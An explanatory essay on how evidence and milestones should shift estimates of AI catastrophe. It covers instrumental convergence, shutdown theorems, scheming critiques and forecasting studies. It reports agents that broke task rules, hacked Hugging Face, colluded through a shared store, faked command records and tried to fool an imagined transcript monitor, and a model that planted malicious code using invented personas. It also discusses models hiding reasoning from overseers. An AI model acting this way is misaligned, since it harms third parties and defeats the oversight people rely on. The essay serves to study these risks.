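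A computer engineer objected that general-purpose chips spread because they were cheap and reliable, and that AI is not yet reliable. He described a water heater whose designer didn't trust the control chip and added a fuse to cut the power if the chip failed. He expected engineers to put similar limits around AI. Shapira answered that he saw no reason for a general AI to be less reliable than a specialised one.

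Companies now offer the same general models for mathematics, programming and office work, so Shapira's forecast looks good so far. But goal-completeness is almost the opposite of having goals of one's own, because a goal-complete AI takes its goal as an input, just as a universal computer takes its program. A perfectly goal-complete AI would be as dangerous as the person who gave it the goal, and that person might be very dangerous. Soares's fear would come true only if the goal someone typed in failed to control what the system was steering towards. A milestone that shows an AI can take on almost any task supports Shapira's forecast but doesn't show whether that failure is likely.

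### Fetching the milk

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Suppose you send a household robot to buy a quart of milk. It needs money, so it takes some from a drawer. It needs enough charge to reach the shop and come back, so it plugs itself in first. It also needs to stay switched on, because it can't bring back the milk if a neighbour turns it off on the way. Nobody told the robot to value money, electricity or staying on, but all of them help it get milk, and they would help just as much if you had sent it for bread.

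Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things, such as survival, resources and better technology, are useful for achieving a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together they suggest that we should expect a superintelligence to seek resources even if we don't know its final goal.

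In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) uses the milk errand to show how this inference can fail. If the robot's only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible, stopping to make itself cleverer or hoard resources would be irrational, because that would delay the milk. Similarly, being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

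The length of a task probably affects whether an AI seeks resources. A robot on a ten-minute errand has too little time to benefit from gathering them, but an agent that spends a month on a project might well gain from securing extra computing power in the first week. So longer tasks could lead to more resource-seeking even if the AI's only goal is the one it was assigned.

An AI that seeks some resources wouldn't necessarily go on to cause a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without obliterating their rivals if they care even modestly about the people who live in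 them. A robot that takes too much money from the drawer is only weak evidence that a more capable one would try to disempower humanity.

It also matters whether the goal outlasts the errand. Once the milk is in the fridge, the robot might simply stop, then fetch bread just as persistently the next day. Such a robot pursues whatever goal you assign but has none of its own. If it came home with extra money no matter what you had sent it to buy, that would suggest a lasting goal. One errand can't reveal this pattern, however long it takes. A lasting goal may also be harmless, such as tidying up wherever the robot goes, and a robot with no lasting goals could still be deadly if its owner sent it to poison a reservoir.

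### What would an agent with random desires do?

To test instrumental convergence, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He represents her desires as a function that gives higher numbers to the possible worlds she likes more. Before we learn anything about Sia, we expect the same number for every world, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another. She chooses the act with the highest expected value.

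If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. For example, she has a 50% chance of preferring to seize a power station over leaving it alone. With three or more options, Gallow shows that she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single known world, while each of two other acts leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. The value of each uncertain act is an average of four random numbers, so it is usually close to the middle of the range. The value of the certain act is one random number, so it is more often very high or very low. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's value is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This formula gives 1 for the certain act and ½ for each of the others. Sia then has about a 40% chance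 of choosing the certain act and about a 30% chance of choosing each of the others.

Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Making herself cleverer might even leave more to chance, since she couldn't be sure what her cleverer self would choose. In an online discussion of an early draft, Gallow explained that Sia is drawn to acts that open up more choices because more of her possible plans begin with them, but their unpredictability makes her less likely to choose them. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a case a reader had raised.

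This is a good argument against treating catastrophe as the default outcome of superintelligence, which is the claim Gallow set out to test. But it doesn't show that superintelligence is safe. A 50% chance of seizing the power station is alarming. Gallow also proves that with *n* options Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. More importantly, developers don't pick an AI's desires at random. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. He sets this aside to find out what follows from instrumental reasoning alone, and concludes that understanding the real dangers will take careful empirical work.

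Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, switching off leads to one final state, and staying on lets the AI choose among three others. If we assign four different rewards to these four states at random, there is a three in four chance that the AI must stay on to get the highest reward.

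Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same method of counting, the AI now does best by entering Dreamland under most ways of assigning rewards. If the method is sound, people have an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless. If it isn't, because a sophisticated AI would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can't infer much about shutdown from counting states either. This dilemma is a serious problem for the theorem as an argument about real systems, though an AI could still resist shutdown for the ordinary reason that it hasn't finished its task.

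### Does it help that AI understands human values?

People used to worry that an AI would follow an instruction to a literal extreme. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic by the standards of fiction about AI. Matthew Barnett thinks language models have made this worry look misguided. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he notes that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably and generally did what he meant rather than what he literally asked.

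MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard to specify a function that could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett argued that by 2023 people could come close by asking a language model. He concluded that the researchers should consider it easier to make AI pursue human aims than they had thought.

They reply that an AI can understand values without acting on them, just as a con artist knows what his victims want and cheats them anyway. Soares says that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, rather than choosing the goal.

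Barnett's claim was narrower than this reply suggests. He distinguished the problem of giving an AI an instruction that captures what you want from the problem of getting it to obey an instruction it understands. He thought MIRI had expected both to be hard, and that language models had made the first much easier. He never said that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be bad at understanding them.

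Both sides expected a superintelligence to understand human values, so by the arithmetic of the last section, that understanding would be almost no evidence about whether it was dangerous. The timing was more informative. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would get so good at language so early, before it could match humans in science generally. If AI understands people before it is powerful enough to threaten them, developers can use that understanding, for instance by asking one model to judge the likely effects of another's plans, which seems like modest good news. When Barnett restated his argument a year later, he emphasised behaviour. Language models usually carry out instructions the way the user intended, which is better evidence still.

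Thorstad offers a similar reason for optimism. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, as an AI does in a story by computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because answering a hypothetical question well is much easier than behaving well under pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably have explained why cheating is wrong, but it still extracted hidden answers during METR's tests.

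### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They reduce the case to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each.

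They argue that an AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The kind of intelligence that can be combined with any goal is, in their view, only instrumental, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a fixed end. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

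Müller and Cannon also imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To threaten humanity, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that dominating the world would improve its chances. They see no reason why a system that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

A defender of the case for risk could say that no goal is really better than another, so an AI would have nothing to discover by reflection, or that an AI might see what is right but have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon accept that either is possible but think each would need a substantial defence of its own. In a reply, Häggström (2021) agrees that their two premises capture an important part of many researchers' thinking about the danger.

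Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals. To remove the risk, though, they would have to show that it would do so, and that it would end up with goals that are good for people. An AI needs some standard to judge its goals by, and if that standard is what it already wants, it may approve of them. They even say that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might be persuaded by them. They also warn that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design it or use it badly.

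### Which observations would separate these views?

A useful experiment would keep the assigned goal fixed and vary the length of the task. Researchers could ask an agent for the same program under conditions in which a person would need an hour, a day or a week to write it. They would leave something within the agent's reach that it had no permission to take, such as another user's password or a large amount of computing power. If instrumental goals grow with task length, the agent should take such things more readily in the longer versions. On Gallow's account, instrumental reasoning alone gives no general reason to expect this, so the result would depend on the task and on how developers had trained the agent.

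The researchers would have to measure how often the agent takes the password per hour of work, not just per run. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking it in each hour, it will take it in 1% of one-hour runs and 33% of 40-hour runs, even though it is no more inclined to do so in the long ones. That would still be a problem for anyone who used the agent, but only a rise in the hourly rate would suggest that longer tasks make the agent more inclined to seek resources.

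They would also need to look at what the agent did with the resources it took. If it took the computing budget because its tests were running slowly, it may only have been pursuing the assigned goal too hard. If it took computing power that couldn't help with the task, or kept it for later, unrelated tasks, that would be evidence of the unintended, lasting goals that Soares fears.

Interrupting agents would test Soares's claim that such a system would treat its developers as one more obstacle. His argument implies that if researchers told agents to stop halfway through a task, those with longer time horizons would more often find a way to continue, unless developers had learned to give them the intended goals. Barnett and Thorstad would expect more capable agents to understand the instruction and obey it. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their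 authorised targets. That result fits Barnett and Thorstad's view better, although OpenAI may have trained Astra specifically to avoid that behaviour.

Researchers could test Müller and Cannon's idea by giving an agent a long project whose harm becomes clear only along the way. For example, an agent told to cut a simulated hospital's costs might discover several days in that the savings come from patients who miss their treatment. If Müller and Cannon are right, more capable agents should be more likely to question the goal at that point. An agent might also object because its developers had trained it to, so the most informative cases would be ones its training hadn't covered.

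## What do safety researchers count as better evidence than finished tasks?

Many safety researchers give more weight to a record of what an AI agent did than to whether it finished the task, because a finished task often looks the same whether the agent did the work properly or cheated. If one agent writes a working program and another steals a password and copies someone else's code, a test that only runs the programs gives both full marks. Those marks are almost no evidence about whether either agent would do harm to reach its goal, but a record of what each one did can be strong evidence.

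Until recently, most such records came from staged experiments, in which researchers invented a tempting situation and watched what a model did. In July 2026, agents in two separate tests of hacking skill attacked real targets that nobody had assigned them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The main outside account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

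Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. But ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally built around a flaw that can't be used to break in.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they reached some private database records and code. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

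Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed from it that a second AI would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

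METR thinks answers to the test mattered less to the agents than people first assumed, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had none. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for those answers. METR used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could get more than one label, and 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared resources or passwords, and 21 in helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

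Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

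### Harmful means to an assigned goal

The attack shows that AI agents will sometimes use harmful means to reach an assigned goal, even when their instructions forbid those means and they acknowledge this in their reasoning. That is evidence for Carlsmith's third premise, that it is hard to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways. It also counts against the hope that a model that understands an instruction will usually obey it.

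The Hugging Face incident doesn't show that the agents had a lasting aim of their own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents did break the rules of those tasks, but they were still trying to pass them.

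Some of their behaviour fits this picture less well. Many agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. One that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own mark would not do this unless it had given up on passing. Some had given up, because they had already seen the flag and assumed the examiner would disqualify them. One researcher suggested to METR that the agents may have cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in certain settings.

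The behaviour also wasn't confined to one test. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI says it emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack. A habit that appears across many tasks looks more like a lasting aim than a single incident does, but training that happened to reward the habit would produce the same pattern. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, METR wants to do this after such incidents, and to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Hugging Face investigation covered neither question.

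Its conclusions about motive are also less certain than its counts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it lied.

### How often does it happen?

The second incident allows a rough estimate of the rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge repeatedly with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

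| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

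The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign. With only 43 runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. That range assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't entirely, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

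These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, where the filters are on. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, much as in ExploitGym. Impossible tasks probably encourage rule-breaking, but they don't fully explain it, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the task's limits.

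For the Hugging Face attack, the participation rate depends on which agents we count. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but 58% of those that used the message board. Among the 533 agents already established there when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Most agents never used the board, but those that found others breaking the rules nearly always followed them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Research at Anthropic also found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Tests that examine one agent at a time may therefore underestimate the risk from many agents working together.

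### Lessons from the ape-language experiments

A year before these incidents, a group at AISI had argued that the evidence for this kind of danger was poor. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They thought researchers' methods were too weak to settle whether AI models scheme, but they didn't claim that scheming was impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

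They compared this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Many people concluded that she could combine words as humans do. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and Nim's trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange, and he may just have learned that making a lot of signs brought food or tickles sooner.

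Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research also relied too much on striking anecdotes. In the best-known one, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 2026 incidents, because we have counts as well as stories, outside investigators read the transcripts, and the organisations under attack saw the effects themselves.

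The incidents also largely answer the complaint that researchers write stories that invite bad behaviour. In one experiment, a model blackmailed an employee over an affair, but the researchers had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which tells us little about how the actor behaves off stage. They also discuss models told to finish a task at all costs and then told to shut down. A model that resists may only be wavering between the two instructions. Researchers could help check this with a harmless version, in which they tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see if it wavers in the same way.

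Nobody gave OpenAI's agents a role to play, and their instructions directed them away from what they did. The AISI case is less clear because the institute hadn't told its agents to avoid manipulating people, and it isn't sure whether they thought the outside world was part of a fictional test.

The criticism about missing controls is still valid. A control is a comparison case in which researchers change only the factor they want to study. In one study, researchers warned that models might hide their abilities in tests, but they had told or trained their models to do so, so the result could simply mean that models follow instructions. To learn whether impossible tasks caused the Hugging Face attack, researchers would have to run the same agents on solvable tasks, and then on impossible ones without a message board. An accident doesn't include these comparisons. After cybersecurity incidents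 involving its own models, Anthropic added a hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, which should make one of these comparisons easier.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as having beliefs and desires. They counted the word "pretending" 137 times in one paper. In its report, METR describes agents as excited and altruistic, and infers their motives largely from their chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. This text can leave out things that influenced the model. In experiments where a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning often didn't mention the hint.

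Besides the chain of thought, the agents' behavior also supports METR's conclusion about the scorer. The agents kept working for days after they could produce the flags, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of commands. Neither would make much sense if the agents had only been trying to get the answers.

Summerfield and colleagues say that a model that could scheme but has no tendency to is less of a risk, because you can tell a fully compliant model what to do, though OpenAI had given its agents instructions too.

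### Signs that developers can correct bad behaviour

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he recalls a worry that as companies used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, models might learn to pursue unwanted instrumental goals and deceive people along the way. The first models heavily trained this way did show warning signs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, o1 often deceived its evaluators, and o3 lied a lot. Even so, Leike thinks that alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, increasingly looks solvable. He adds, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the problem hasn't been solved yet and people have to keep working on it.

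An August 2026 study by Anthropic supports him. The company asked Claude to act as an automated alignment researcher and correct ten known failures in other models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Claude looked for changes to the models' training and improved them through repeated testing. A successful fix had to raise the score on a safety benchmark without making the model less capable. It also had to work on larger models and on tests Anthropic had kept out of the process.

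Claude found fixes for all ten failures. The best fixes also worked in simulated hostile conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Anthropic's technical account calls this gap the "safety headroom". For example, a hypothetical model that started at 60 out of 100 would have reached 94 with Claude's fix and 68 with the humans' fix.

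This affects how people should read milestones in ability. If AI can do much of the work of making AI safe, a more capable system could reduce the danger as well as add to it. But people already knew about all ten failures and could measure them. After its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment that severe, and it couldn't find a single root cause. It did find that what it calls biased reasoning has become less common across its released models, which it suspects is due to newer training methods. A company can apparently get better at correcting the failures it measures and still be surprised by others.

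### The part that nobody has tested

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic than Leike about the future but not about today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thinks it would be a close call whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what a typical human would. But he worries that the good behaviour of present models hasn't tested the hard part of alignment.

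One hard part is supervising a system whose work people can't judge. Claude could correct deception because researchers had a test that recognised it. But if an AI proposes a redesign of a country's power grid that no engineer can follow, its supervisors can't tell whether the proposal is honest, so they can't reliably reward honest proposals and reject dishonest ones. No program can check whether a plan will be good for people in the way a computer checked the Riemann proof for mathematicians.

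If Hubinger is right, good behaviour today is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Alignment may be easy at every level of ability, or it may be easy now and become very hard later. We would expect the models of 2026 to mostly behave well in either case, so their good behaviour barely favours one possibility over the other.

Optimists can fairly reply that some older pessimistic arguments can already be tested. Those arguments implied that an intelligent machine would be a ruthless optimiser, and language models have turned out to be much more like people. Anyone who made that prediction should have become less confident in the arguments behind it. But the July attacks are evidence in the other direction, because hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems for the sake of a test score, which looks a good deal like ruthless optimisation.

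The outcome may also depend on how hard people try. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's investigation, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if there is political will for international coordination and major investment in safety. Evidence that a failure can be fixed should therefore reassure forecasters only to the extent that they expect someone to fix it.

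### When a model can recognise a test

Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere only if the model would act the same way in both. In 2015, American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during those tests. The cars passed, but the results were weak evidence of how much they polluted on the road.

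When models can recognise safety tests, a pass loses nearly all of its value as evidence, but a failure remains fairly informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would misbehave in real use. She has a test that a well-behaved model passes 99% of the time and a badly behaved one passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, her estimate falls to 2.5%. But if a badly behaved model would recognise nine in ten such tests and behave well whenever it did, it would pass 91% of the time. A pass would then lower her estimate only to 18.7%, while a failure would still raise it to 69%.

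In experiments, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations when asked, an ability the researchers called "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program which can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. They are right that "awareness" is too strong a word, but software can behave differently during tests without being aware of anything, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. A forecaster only needs to know whether a model's behaviour depends on features that tests have and real use lacks. Researchers could find out by giving a model the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one.

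OpenAI's agents had read about the test they were taking, and many of them worked hard to look honest to the examiner they imagined. They faked records of their commands but showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought, apparently because they assumed the examiner wouldn't read it. Investigators learned so much partly because the chain of thought was left undisguised. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. In earlier experiments, models that were penalised during training for cheating in their written reasoning learned to leave it out. If future models learn to do the same, investigators will learn less from their reasoning.

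GPT-6 Astra scored 0% in OpenAI's test for exceeding an authorised target. This is good news if Astra would behave the same way outside the test, but a model that behaved well only because it detected the test could also have scored 0%.

A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can also look worse than it is. AISI doesn't know when, or how fully, Mythos 5 recognized that its targets were real. An agent that deceives someone it believes is fictional is less alarming than one that knowingly deceives a real person, though the malicious code would have done the same damage either way.

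## What do forecasters say a milestone would do to their estimates?

Forecasters can say how much a milestone would change their estimates before it happens, when no one is yet excited or frightened by it. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, has run three relevant projects. In the first two, most forecasters said that feats of AI ability would barely change their estimates of the odds of catastrophe. In the third, experts thought a catastrophe five times as likely after rapid AI progress as after slow progress. Arithmetic explains much of the apparent contradiction between these results.

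### Scoring a question by what its answer would teach

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a very accurate record on short-range questions. They asked each person for plausible events that would greatly raise their estimate of the risk, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most useful questions. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, most with exact conditions for a yes or a no.

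Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, spending about a minute on each of the 75 and about 20 minutes on each of the 13 on the final list. For each question, they gave the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction if the answer was yes. Eleven experts also rated a few questions each. On average, the superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate, counting how likely each answer is. An event that would terrify her scores low if she is nearly certain it won't happen. An event she is nearly certain of also scores low, because she has already allowed for it. The formula is:

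value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far her new probability *q* is from her old probability *p*. It equals *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction near zero has little uncertainty to remove, so her scores will be tiny whatever the question. To compare people fairly, the researchers divide each score by that person's highest possible score, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The result ranges from 0% for a question that would teach her nothing to 100% for one that would remove all her uncertainty about extinction.

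One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts or elections. If that happened, the extinction estimate would jump to 10%. Since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, this scenario accounted for half of the forecaster's total risk, and the estimate should halve if the event doesn't happen. With logarithms to base 2, the distance from the original estimate is 0.529 for a yes and 0.000219 for a no, and their probability-weighted sum is 0.00286. The oracle's value would be 0.01141, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

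Suppose the same person gave an AI a 43% chance of passing some famous test, and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 0.11% if it did. That question would score 0.05% of the maximum, about 500 times less than the previous question.

A high score is possible even when the forecaster probably won't learn anything dramatic. In the real case, the forecaster saw a 99.5% chance that nothing would happen and their estimate would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Nearly all of the value came from the 0.5% chance that something would happen.

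### Harm and ability

The table shows how the superforecasters rated some of the questions. The multiple is the average factor by which a yes answer would change their estimated probability of extinction.

| Event | Deadline | Average probability | Multiple if yes | Superforecasters' score (% of maximum) | Experts' score (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34 | not asked |
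| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, free movement or similar | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will become feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37 | 0.18 |
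| No AI is both very capable and shown to be aligned | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37 | 14.71 |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14 | 4.19 |

Events in which AI harms people or seeks power mostly scored well above demonstrations of ability. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer can pass for a person in a long conversation. The superforecasters thought it fairly likely that one could, but said this would hardly worry them more. Questions about AI chess and AI films, which were popular on public forecasting sites, scored 0.00%. Revenue is an exception to the pattern, since it measures growth rather than harm.

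The ranking among the harmful events is much less trustworthy. The 3.55% score comes largely from the person in the worked example, and the other seven answers average about 0.5%. The 6.34% score also depends heavily on one strong opinion among only seven raters. No difference between two questions was statistically significant. When the researchers simulated drawing other samples from the same answers, the power-seeking question most reliably scored above the others.

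As summarised, a yes to that question requires that developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost over $5 million after it does something like hacking or gathering significant resources. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, but whether that counts probably depends on details such as whether stopping a set of runs is the same as disabling the AI. On average, the superforecasters had said a yes would make them more than twice as worried, though from a very low starting point.

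The experts found different questions informative. Their top question was whether, by 2070, any AI would be both very capable and shown to be aligned. If none were, the experts would become about 1.5 times as worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters would take it as a sign that nobody had built very capable AI. So the same event could move two reasonable people's estimates in opposite directions, because each would explain it differently.

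The experts also cared more about human-machine parity, which would multiply their estimates by 1.4 on average. Only four of them rated that question, so the figure could easily change in a larger study. They expected to learn much more from events between 2031 and 2070 (an average score of 5.9%) than from those by 2030 (0.63%). This was one of the study's few statistically significant differences.

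Interviews seem to be a good way to find informative questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high for informativeness, on average, as popular ones from forecasting sites. That isn't very surprising, because people on those sites pick questions they find interesting in themselves, while the interviewers were looking for signs of extinction risk. A milestone's popularity with forecasters is therefore a poor guide to how much it should change anyone's estimate of that risk.

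### Can people predict their own reactions?

Nobody knows yet how well forecasters predict what a milestone would do to their estimates. The researchers suggest checking by asking the same people again as the 2030 questions resolve. Conditional forecasts are also hard to give, and many participants at first gave inconsistent answers. For example, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% can't also give an event a 5% chance and say that extinction would be 10% likely if it happened, because those two answers imply that the overall chance of extinction is at least 0.5%. The survey flagged such answers so that people could revise them.

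*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats such conflicts as useful. In its example, a forecaster starts with an estimate of 10%, then thinks about a related event and finds that her answers about it imply 13%. Thinking about a milestone has changed her estimate before anything has happened.

Something like this may have happened to the superforecasters. Seven of them took part in another survey in early 2024, in which they considered every combination of four alarming events from the original study. By then one had raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say that events in the intervening months could explain this, or the exercise of thinking through the combinations. Both forecasters moved further than the superforecasters had said, on average,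 that most individual milestones would move them. By conservation of expected evidence, each should have put the chance of ever making such a jump at about one in four at most.

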